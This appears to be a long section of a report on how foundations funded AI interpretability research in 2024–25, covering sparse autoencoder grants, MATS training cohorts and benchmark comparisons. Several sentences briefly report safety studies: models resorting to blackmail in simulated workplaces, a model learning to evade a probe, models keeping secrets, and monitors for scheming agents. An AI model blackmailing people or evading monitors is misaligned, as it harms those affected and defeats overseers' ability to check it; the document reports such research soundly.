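Suppose a university group asks for $300,000 to develop a new loss function for SAEs. In a pilot study on a Gemma 2 model, the group's SAE has 15% lower reconstruction error than a standard SAE when both use an average of 50 features per token.

In the area on feature representations, the group could meet the eligibility condition by naming reconstruction error, which was on the foundation's list of limitations. But the proposal would be weak, because making a small change to an existing technique and judging the result by the field's most common metric is close to the foundation's definition of hill-climbing.

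A grantmaker would also want to know why the error fell, and feature absorption is one possible reason. When a snake feature activates in place of the general feature for words beginning with S, the SAE can use the freed slot to describe something else in the activation. The error then falls at equal sparsity, even though the SAE has become less useful to an auditor.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, illustrate the opposite case. They arrange their features in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The reconstruction part of the loss becomes

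$$\sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where the reconstruction for each *m* uses only the first *m* features. The smallest group has little room for features as specific as snakes, so it is better off with an S feature that has no exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than some rivals but are much better at separating concepts, and that this advantage grows with the size of the SAE. A funder who looked only at error for a given sparsity would have turned them down.

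The group could improve its application by running SAEBench at several levels of sparsity and showing that absorption hadn't increased. Starting from a different problem would improve it more. For instance, the new loss could let a few features be active on every token without penalty, and the group could test whether those features capture a token's position. The project would then challenge an assumption behind SAEs, and the lower error would be evidence against that assumption.

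In the applications area, the original proposal would be ineligible. It has no practical task, so there is nothing on which to compare the SAE with the best black-box method. Suppose the group adds one: getting a model to stop concealing information. The results might look like this:

| Method | Tests in which the model conceals information |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40% |
| Steering with the standard SAE | 25% |
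| Steering with the new SAE | 20% |
| Ordinary steering | 18% |
| Best prompt | 15% |
| Best prompt and the new SAE together | 9% |

The new SAE is better than the old one, but a developer choosing a single method would write a better prompt instead. The result in the last row could make the project worth funding, since the foundation explicitly allowed for combinations that beat either kind of method alone. The group would still have to show that the combination didn't damage the model's other abilities.

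It would also have to choose features for the standard SAE as carefully as for its own. Otherwise, the five-point gain might come entirely from better feature choices rather than from the loss function. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), steering with SAEs can match LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, on standard tests if researchers select and label the features well.

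### Four ways a laboratory result can influence a funder

A funder can take a result like Golden Gate Claude as proof that a field is tractable, a method to extend, a standard to beat, or a sign that others are already paying for the work. These interpretations can lead to opposite decisions, because tractability is a reason to fund more interpretability research and existing company funding is a reason to fund something else.

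The call gives some evidence that the foundation considered the research tractable. It would hardly have used the word "breakthrough" if it thought nobody could find features. But the foundation had funded interpretability since before the SAE results, and it wrote in 2025 that the practical benefits were still limited. The call doesn't show that SAEs made the foundation more willing to fund the field as a whole.

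Open Philanthropy welcomed work that extended sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but mostly by putting them to new uses. Researchers could propose using SAE features in probes or in training against bad behavior without promising a better SAE. Proposals to improve SAEs needed a more ambitious idea than slightly reducing their error.

The call most clearly used SAEs as a standard to beat, at least in the area on feature representations. Every applicant in that area had to name a limitation of sparse dictionary learning, and the recommended benchmark had "SAE" in its name. In the applications area, SAEs were among the methods to be compared with whatever worked best, often a prompt.

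The text also strongly supports the idea that SAEs already had enough attention, though the staff wrote about the number of researchers, not who paid them. They came closer to an argument about money in the research area on externalizing reasoning, where they required applicants to go further than companies already had reason to go. The foundation didn't make that argument about SAEs, though its remarks can naturally be read that way because companies had trained the largest ones.

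### From the call to a grant

A call shows what a funder told applicants, but not how the funder compared their applications. At Open Philanthropy, an investigator talked to the applicant, sometimes consulted other people, and wrote up the case for the grant so that colleagues could discuss it. The call doesn't show whether an investigator was impressed by a laboratory's result or had grown tired of it.

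Proposals could also change before they were funded. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel described steering applicants toward better-targeted or more ambitious projects. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something in software verification. If a grantmaker can change a request this much, the wording of a call is a poor guide to what the foundation will fund.

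In June 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $499,597 over three years for a project at Berkeley built on SAEs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025). Emma Pierson, who leads the project, had used SAEs to find features of text that predict an outcome, such as the words in a restaurant review that go with a high rating. A language model then turned those features into hypotheses that people could test. The grant funds the use of the same technique to find which features of prompts make AI models respond harmfully.

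It is not public whether the grant came through the call, but the project would fit. The foundation had asked for practical uses of SAEs as well as alternatives to them, and Pierson's project uses SAEs to sort text and may also try Matryoshka SAEs. It could succeed even if SAEs never reveal the true features of a language model.

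## Fellowships and training programs

Open Philanthropy funded junior researchers indirectly through MATS. The foundation paid the program, the program picked mentors, and the mentors picked scholars and helped them decide what to study. A scholar could therefore live on the foundation's money without describing a project to it, whereas an applicant to its $40 million call had to persuade its staff that a particular project was worth doing.

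### Who paid for MATS

Between May 2024 and March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended at least $9.45 million for MATS. More than half of this was for the program's sixth and seventh rounds, in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit that had offered to pay the scholars' stipends the previous winter, received $2,381,609, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). MATS itself received $3,382,029 a month later, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024).

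The rest helped scholars carry out their projects and continue them after the main program. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) lists $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars, an average of at least about $71,000 each. Open Philanthropy added $660,000 for the winter cohort's research expenses (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, 2024) and $2,321,550 to extend that cohort's projects (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, 2025).

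About $8.1 million of the total came under capacity building, the part of Open Philanthropy's work that brings people into a field and supports them there. The $40 million call came from the technical AI safety team, and the stars and daggers in that call didn't apply to MATS. In its grant descriptions, the foundation named interpretability as one of MATS's fields, along with alignment and governance, but didn't specify how many scholars should work on it or what methods they should use.

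MATS had other donors too. In their review of the winter 2023–24 program, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and many Manifund donors, especially the regrantor Tristan Hume. They wrote that they couldn't have run the program without this money. Hume works at Anthropic and co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, so a researcher who contributed to the laboratories' SAE results was also helping to decide which training programs got funding.

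### What the money bought

That winter, MATS scholars received $4,800 a month, or about $12,000 for the ten weeks in Berkeley. They also got housing, an office, and reimbursement for travel and computing. The stipend was equivalent to $30 an hour, down from $40 the summer before. MATS had asked former scholars how little they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and about a third would have accepted no stipend. The lower rate freed enough money for roughly 18 more places, though MATS heard of one person who did not apply because of the reduction.

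MATS had 429 applicants for 63 places, but most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for because the program was short of money.

MATS chooses its mentors before its scholars. Its executives ask how much a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and what the mentor would do without MATS. Each mentor then sets the tests for applicants. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors.

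Funders have some influence at this stage. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of scholars MATS can support depends on how much it raises, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors. A foundation that disliked the list of mentors could give less. But this gives the foundation less precise control than a call for proposals, because it is judging mentors rather than choosing between projects.

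The shortage of places also favored established mentors. MATS gave each place to the mentor with whom it expected an additional scholar to add the most value, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a newcomer got one. Many of the most experienced interpretability researchers worked at AI companies. MATS (2024) advertised its winter 2024–25 program with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the University of California, Berkeley, and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

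The executives knew that a cohort of 60 was large enough to change what the field worked on, since they estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world. A fifth of the projects in the summer 2023 cohort involved mechanistic interpretability, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. The following winter, 37% of the scholars' final talks involved it, and 52% were on interpretability of some kind. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much. They planned to cut the share of mechanistic interpretability to make room for evaluations, scalable oversight and control (research on using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm). MATS aimed for about 35% of scholars' research in summer 2024 to be on interpretability.

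### Neel Nanda's stream

Ten of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 worked with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Applicants had to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. Nanda admitted 30 people to a remote training phase, which began with three weeks of lectures, reading groups and pair programming. They read *Towards Monosemanticity*, learned about sparse autoencoders, and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. They then spent two weeks on research in pairs, and Nanda chose the ten mainly on the results.

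Some of the trainees who weren't selected had received a prorated stipend. Fifteen people took part without a stipend because there wasn't enough money. For a funder, the training is a cheap way to find out who is good at research, but every participant, selected or not, learns the subject from one person's reading list.

By the summer 2025 round, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and more than 30 papers had come from MATS, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. One of them, Arthur Conmy, had joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and become a MATS mentor.

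### SAE papers before and after early 2025

If mentors set the topics, each cohort's papers should reflect its mentors' interests at the time. MATS publishes lists of its scholars' work, and the titles and abstracts show how much of it was about SAEs. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists the winter 2023–24 papers, and there is a similar list for summer 2024. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) published summaries of the posters scholars presented at the end of the program.

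| Cohort | Work counted | On SAEs or close relatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 19 papers | 3 | 16% |
| Summer 2024 | 35 papers | 11 | 31% |
| Summer 2025 | 71 posters | 1 | 1% |

About half of the summer 2024 papers are on interpretability, and most of those are on SAEs, so the planned cut in interpretability doesn't show up in them. Papers are an imperfect guide to how scholars spent their time, since some subjects lead to papers faster than others. SAE research is probably one of the faster subjects, because a scholar can train an SAE on a small model in a few days, compare it with the previous one, and write up the difference.

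Four of the 11 papers from that summer propose new designs for SAEs or new ways to train them. For example, BatchTopK lets an SAE use more features on difficult tokens and fewer on easy ones while keeping the average number fixed. Much of this is the kind of work that Open Philanthropy's staff later discouraged as hill-climbing.

Another four used SAEs. In one, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso and others found directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film. Altering these directions could make the model refuse questions it could answer, or invent facts about people it didn't recognize. In another, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small models. They removed some of it with few side effects, but removing several topics at once did at least as much damage as an existing method.

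The remaining three are about how well SAEs work. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE on the directions that another SAE had learned. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so it wasn't a basic unit of the model's representations. They also moved features from large SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller SAEs lacked. The following February, Open Philanthropy's staff listed the failure to find basic units among the method's faults.

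One year later, only one of the 71 posters was on SAEs. At the summer 2024 rate, there would have been about 22. Posters and papers aren't directly comparable, because every scholar had to contribute to the poster session and some projects never become papers, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. The one SAE poster, by Lily Sun and Nick Jiang, uses SAEs to search and compare collections of text, much as Emma Pierson's project at Berkeley does.

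Interpretability as a whole fell less steeply. Eleven posters, or 15%, were in the interpretability track, and several in other tracks also used models' internals. One of these was about whether a model can learn to evade a probe it has never encountered.

The change was more gradual than the table suggests, because the table leaves out winter 2024–25. During Nanda's training phase that winter, Caples, Nainani and colleagues worked on using SAE features to trace computations through a larger model (*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, 2025). David Chanin, who had described feature absorption, also continued to work on SAEs at MATS. With a mentor, he built an artificial dataset for testing them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the dataset by arguing that existing benchmarks are often too noisy to tell a better SAE design from a worse one.

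### Mentors or funders?

Seven of the 11 SAE papers from summer 2024 have Nanda or Conmy as a co-author, which fits the view that laboratory staff passed their interests on to foundation-funded researchers. Ethan Perez of Anthropic also co-wrote seven papers on the same list, but none is about SAEs. They cover models that mislead people, attacks that get around safeguards, and similar problems. Project topics depended on the mentor's own line of research, not on whether the mentor's employer had published famous SAE results.

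MATS, a training program, also helped develop the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method. In September 2023, shortly before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that SAEs find readable features in language models. MATS counts the paper among its scholars' work. Cunningham later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which scaled up the result. The next scholars learned the method partly from Anthropic's papers.

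The summer 2025 posters are better evidence of mentors' influence. Nanda and Conmy supervised six of the 11 in the interpretability track, and only one of those six was on SAEs. Both mentors had moved from SAEs to other questions, and so had their scholars. Two of Nanda's scholars steered models to behave as if they were not being tested. Two others studied why training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general. Conmy's scholar Bartosz Cywiński trained models to keep a secret and compared black-box and white-box methods of extracting it.

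Neel Nanda had become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse engineer models, and more optimistic about practical uses of interpretability, according to the MATS page *Neel Nanda*. This shift began several months before Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. His team at Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in early 2025.

It is unclear whether the foundation's February 2025 call for alternatives to SAEs also influenced the August posters. Some of them match it closely. Cywiński's comparison of white-box and black-box methods, for example, is just what the foundation wanted from applied projects. But the foundation also asked for new ways to find the features a network represents, and the posters contain little of that. The foundation and the mentors may have been responding to the same disappointments. MATS's grants carried no published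 condition about SAEs, so if the foundation did influence the scholars' topics, it probably did so by changing what mentors thought was worth doing.

In the winter 2023–24 MATS program, mentors most commonly shaped a scholar's project rather than assigning it. Many fewer mentors than expected found that MATS had advanced their own research, and about three quarters said that they would otherwise have spent the time on the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The program would have been a fairly inefficient way for a laboratory to use foundation money to get its research done.

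A foundation that wanted to reduce the laboratories' influence could pay for more mentors from outside them, if enough were available. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 prospective mentors for that round, of whom 57 took part, so there was some choice. But MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field was short of senior people who could supervise others. Turning away mentors from AI companies would have worsened that shortage.

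### From a place on a program to a job

MATS is one of several ways into the field. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs, SPAR matches part-time researchers with remote mentors, LASR Labs runs small teams in London that write papers, and PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines. People often attend more than one program. Can Rager, for example, studied physics, then moved into language models through ARENA and AI Safety Camp. According to MATS's *Can Rager*, he and Adam Karvonen started SAEBench during the summer 2024 cohort, in collaboration with Nanda and Decode Research, an organization that builds interpretability tools.

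Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the cohort that produced SAEBench, and within a year it was recommending the benchmark to applicants in its own call for proposals. The recommendation looks less independent than it would if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the benchmark's developers. But its training money had produced a way to test sparse autoencoders as well as more enthusiasm for them.

Joseph Bloom, whom Manifund's regrantors backed early, joined Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24 and co-wrote a paper applying SAEs to a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. According to MATS, he now leads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Several funders and a program each paid for a small part of his move from independent research to government.

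Figures for whole cohorts are less clear. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors, who had chosen their own scholars, thought that 41% of those they assessed could get an offer from an AI laboratory's safety team within a year, and that 16% could found a research organization. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* has firmer numbers for the 36 scholars who stayed on from April to July 2024. Three quarters published something, although this included blog posts and code, and conferences accepted 57% of what they published.

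### Can researchers change topic?

A defender of training grants could argue that the topic of a scholar's paper doesn't matter much. A paper from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) project may be out of date in a year, but the foundation has also helped train a researcher who can run experiments, judge evidence and move to another topic.

Several researchers' careers support this. Karvonen worked on SAEs at MATS in summer 2024 and returned a year later to train models to report on their own internal states. Benjamin Wright helped write an SAE paper about models that play board games, then worked on a study in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. Jacob Drori moved from reverse engineering small networks to studying how training can make a model's written reasoning misleading.

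Researchers can also use their skills to critically test a method they have worked on. Joshua Engels co-authored one of the new SAE designs from summer 2024. He later joined MATS as one of Nanda's scholars, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve on ordinary probes. A fair test of this kind requires someone who knows how to train a good SAE.

Newcomers can also learn the subject quickly. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in summer 2025 had little experience with mechanistic interpretability, and he reported that they were doing very well halfway through. If it takes a few months to become useful in a field, a funder loses less by backing a method that later falls out of favor.

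The reply is a good reason to fund training, but mentors still influence what scholars work on. Scholars who can change topic easily may do so when their mentors do, which helps when the mentors notice early that a method isn't working. If most mentors are wrong at the same time, a large supply of adaptable scholars will help them pursue the mistake further.

### Grants and fellowships for individuals

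Scholars who wanted to continue after MATS often needed a grant. In winter 2023–24, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for grants to cover the extension phase, and 30 received them. To prepare scholars to apply, MATS designed their research plans around the fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the program, 69% of scholars lacked confidence in writing a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident, but more of them saw funding as an obstacle than before.

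When deciding which scholars could stay, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement and any outside grant, which it treated as an independent opinion on the scholar's research. A grantmaker could reject a project that a mentor had overrated, but the fund approved 71% of these applications, and MATS accepted 72% of those who applied to stay. Open Philanthropy also funded individuals' career development, such as graduate study or time to retrain, which let some people enter the field without a mentor choosing them.

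Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships are for people much further along in their careers. It announced 25 fellows and up to $12 million in December 2024, then 28 fellows and more than $18 million in November 2025. These awards average up to $480,000 per person in 2024 and over $640,000 in 2025, the latter at least 40 times a MATS stipend. AI2050 covers many subjects besides interpretability, including uses of AI in science and its effects on society. An established researcher with that much money can hire students and choose their topics, so a fellowship adds a mentor to the field, usually at a university.

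The Anthropic Fellows Program resembles MATS in some ways, but Anthropic funds it, so the money doesn't count as philanthropy. Its fellows were still developing SAEs in 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included their work on a new variety. A foundation deciding whether to fund similar projects would have to ask what its money could add.

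## Grants made in 2024 and 2025 and interpretability's share

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team granted $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 total covered more than 200 grants. The foundation says the February call contributed to the increase but doesn't report how much it granted through the call or how many applications it received. The $40 million it had planned to spend on the call would be about a quarter of the 2025 total.

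The foundation gave more because better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable. Coefficient Giving recalls that by early 2025 the field was now short of money and people more than useful lines of research. That argument applies to black-box testing as much as to interpretability, so it isn't evidence that the laboratories' sparse-autoencoder (SAE) results persuaded anyone to spend more.

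### Six grants

At least six of the foundation's grants from these two years name interpretability or use one of its methods. They total $4.9 million.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Through the February 2025 call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas) | January 2024 | $1,000,000 | Models' internal pictures of the user and themselves | No |
| Northeastern University (David Bau) | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Interpreting large language models | No |
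| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | September 2024 | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring | No |
| Timaeus | January 2025 | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses | No |
| Sincxpress Education | March 2025 | $30,000 | Online course | |
| University of California, Berkeley (Emma Pierson) | June 2025 | $499,597 | Behavior of leading AI models | |

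The first four grants were made before the call opened. An empty cell means the grant's route isn't public, though a course doesn't fit any of the five kinds of support the call offered. Pierson's project is therefore the only one of the six that appears to have come from the call.

Open Philanthropy describes Bau's grant as following its support of November 2022, and the new grant is nearly twice as large. The foundation chose to back Bau's laboratory almost a year before Anthropic published its first SAE results, and it could easily have renewed that support without them.

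Of the three grants from 2025, only the smallest has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title. According to Good Ventures' *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*, the course would go on the teaching site Udemy, and its fees would help pay for free YouTube videos.

Other grants may have involved a model's internals even if their descriptions didn't mention interpretability. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, mentions Open Philanthropy projects on misalignment in agents that operate a computer and on why transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail at questions that take several steps. It gives no amounts. Someone studying the second problem might trace the steps inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when a model named Sacramento as the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, or might only write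 many test questions.

### What the largest grant paid for

Timaeus received the most money of the six, in two grants. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, the group uses singular learning theory to study how training data and a network's design determine the way it generalizes. This is a mathematical theory about why a learner settles on one solution when several fit the data. In its simplest form, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

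$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss, and λ measures the solution's complexity.

Suppose a crude rule has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, and a more accurate rule has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 40. With 10,000 examples, the formula favors the crude rule, because its extra loss adds a penalty of 100, while the accurate rule's extra complexity adds about 276. With 100,000 examples, those penalties are 1,000 and about 345, so the formula favors the accurate rule. The switch happens at around 31,000 examples. A researcher who could detect such switches might learn when a network acquires a new mechanism, and perhaps which data caused it. However, the formula describes an idealized learner, and ordinary training may not follow it.

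Timaeus applies this theory to neural networks and calls the work developmental interpretability. Manifund's regrantors backed the idea in 2023, when the group was still trying to show that it could work. In a later Manifund request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus sought to extend its funding from six months to about a year and apply the research to more immediate safety problems. It hoped this would eventually lead to safety tests based on an understanding of the model.

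### How much of it went to sparse autoencoders

Only Pierson's grant, for using SAEs to analyze text, clearly builds on the method. It accounts for about 10% of the $4.9 million.

None of the six descriptions mentions looking for an alternative to SAEs. Timaeus comes closest, since it tries to explain a network by how it formed rather than by listing its features. But it had been doing this since 2023 and received its grant before the foundation asked for alternatives. The course doesn't fit either category. The one- or two-sentence descriptions of the Harvard, Northeastern and Geiger grants name a subject but no method, so any of the three groups could have used the money to train SAEs.

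The known grants therefore fit poorly with the idea that Open Philanthropy backed the laboratories' favorite method. They also provide little evidence that it found many of the alternatives it had asked for in February. Grants from that call may show a different pattern, but almost none of them can be identified.

### Interpretability's share

The three grants from 2024 come to $2.8 million, or 6.2% of the technical safety team's giving that year. The three from 2025 come to $2.1 million, or 1.3% of a much larger total. More than 200 grants went out in 2025, so these three are too few to establish that interpretability's share fell by four fifths.

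Interpretability's share also depends on what counts as interpretability and which total it is compared with. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives wider totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, which cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Training grants belong with these wider totals because most of the money for MATS came under capacity building.

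| What counts as interpretability, 2024–25 | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six grants | $4.9 million | $203 million, technical safety | 2.4% |
| The six without Harvard and Berkeley | $3.4 million | $203 million, technical safety | 1.7% |
| The six and FAR.AI's general support | $33.6 million | $203 million, technical safety | 16.5% |
| The six and 35% of MATS | $8.2 million | $519 million, wider total | 1.6% |
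| The six and all of MATS and ARENA | $15.4 million | $519 million, wider total | 3.0% |

The second row uses a stricter definition of interpretability, which leaves out the Harvard and Pierson grants. Researchers can use probes to study whether a model has an internal representation of its user, without any reverse engineering, and Pierson's project may not explain a model's internals at all. Someone who counts probing as interpretability, as Open Philanthropy did in its call, would include the Harvard grant.

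FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, makes by far the biggest difference to interpretability's share. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, an unofficial copy of the foundation's record, lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025. The money pays for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship program, and a governance team. Some of it may fund interpretability, but clearly not all of it. If a tenth went to interpretability, the share in the first row would rise from 2.4% to 3.8%.

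The 35% for MATS is the program's own target for summer 2024. ARENA's grant of about $1.04 million (Longterm Wiki, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*) was for teaching machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. Students can also use those skills outside interpretability, so the last row is an upper limit for the training grants it includes.

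Sampling the foundation's grants doesn't give a reliable estimate of interpretability's share. Open Philanthropy's partial list from around early 2025 has 25 grants under AI risk, and the 24 with amounts total $27.9 million. Only the grant to Timaeus is recognizably for interpretability, and it makes up 5.6% of that total. But much of the money was for policy and governance. Only nine of the 24 grants look like technical research from their titles, and Timaeus received a third of their combined amount. Both estimates depend on a single grant of ordinary size.

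A reasonable guess is that interpretability received between 5% and 15% of the technical money in 2025. The average grant was at most $785,000, so reaching 5% would require about seven more interpretability grants of that size, and reaching 15% would require about 27 more. Either seems possible, since a third of the call's research areas concerned model transparency. Max Nadeau, another program officer, had also done interpretability research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, so Mendel wasn't the only one on the team who could judge such proposals.

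Some later awards will be just as hard to classify. In April 2026, the University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) reported $270,000 from Coefficient Giving for a study of whether models might learn to skip the written reasoning that supervisors read. The study concerns transparency, but not necessarily a model's internals. Coefficient Giving has also granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away in all of 2025.

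### Grants made through other groups

FAR.AI ran a separate grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the staff had little capacity to evaluate applications, so they could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. This favors people the experts already know, much as regranting does.

FAR.AI lists four grants, without amounts. Three are for work on attacks on models and defenses against them. In the fourth, Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go, using weak-to-strong generalization, one of the research directions in OpenAI's 2023 call. Much interpretability research has the same aim, but the project's one-sentence description doesn't show whether it involves the networks' internals.

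Manifund's regrantors mostly made smaller grants. Their largest in 2025, according to Manifund, included $25,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, $24,000 for a second phase of research on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons inside language models, and $10,000 for Inspect Evals. The weapons project might count as interpretability if the researchers find where a model stores the knowledge. Timaeus received more than 60 times as much from Open Philanthropy as the weapons project did from Manifund's regrantors, so early grants like these matter mainly when a larger funder later supports the work.

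### Pooled funds with governments and companies

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, in which foundations pool money with governments and companies. Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined at the start, along with Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and others. The partners planned to give up to $20 million in total, with up to $1.3 million per project, plus computing power.

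UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards. By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. The announcement gives no figure for Schmidt Sciences or Anthropic. If the 60 projects received all the money, the average award was £450,000.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. About 7% of all applications succeeded, and 59% of those shortlisted did.

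How much of the £27 million went to interpretability is not public. UK AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields covered, and describes three projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose components propose and check hypotheses in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio was also on the Alignment Project's advisory board.
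- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

None of the three example projects tries to explain a trained network from its internals. LawZero's is closer to the work on externalizing reasoning that Open Philanthropy wanted. Ganguli was one of Open Philanthropy's six interpretability recipients in 2022, so counting grants to people known for interpretability would wrongly include Ganguli's project. But the institute chose the three examples to show variety, and the other 57 projects could include plenty of interpretability work.

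The AI Safety Fund has a clearer record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, and it had over $10 million. In 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body.

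None of the 11 titles mentions interpretability. The fund's calls had been about biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so an interpretability researcher would have had to present a project as work on one of those topics. Apollo Research, which had just written the review of mechanistic interpretability for Schmidt Sciences, received money to build black-box monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

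Three of the four companies behind the fund had published the best-known SAE results, but the money they pooled with foundations went to testing. The companies may have thought that their own interpretability teams didn't need outside help, or that independent tests of their models would be more credible. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over and said it would spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety and security.

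## The negative results of 2025 and the dispute over funding

Between January and March 2025, researchers published three large comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods, and the simpler methods performed better in all three. After the last of them, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority. An argument followed about how much effort and money interpretability deserved.

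### Finding and steering 500 concepts

AxBench, the January benchmark in which prompting beat every steering method, tested how well methods could detect a concept in a text and get a model to write about it. For each test, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from automatically generated labels for Gemma Scope's learned features, so every concept already had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. The detection test also included deliberately misleading passages that used a related word in another sense. For example, a test for riverbanks might include a passage about savings banks.

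The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the user's instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

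Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge no matter what the user asks would therefore score badly.

| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (further training) | | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
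| Counting words | 0.914 | |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest white-box methods, beat SAEs at both tasks. The researcher averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

The last row suggests that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, barely above the score for counting words. Choosing features that detected concepts better did not improve steering. Linear probes were also excellent at detection but steered worse than SAEs.

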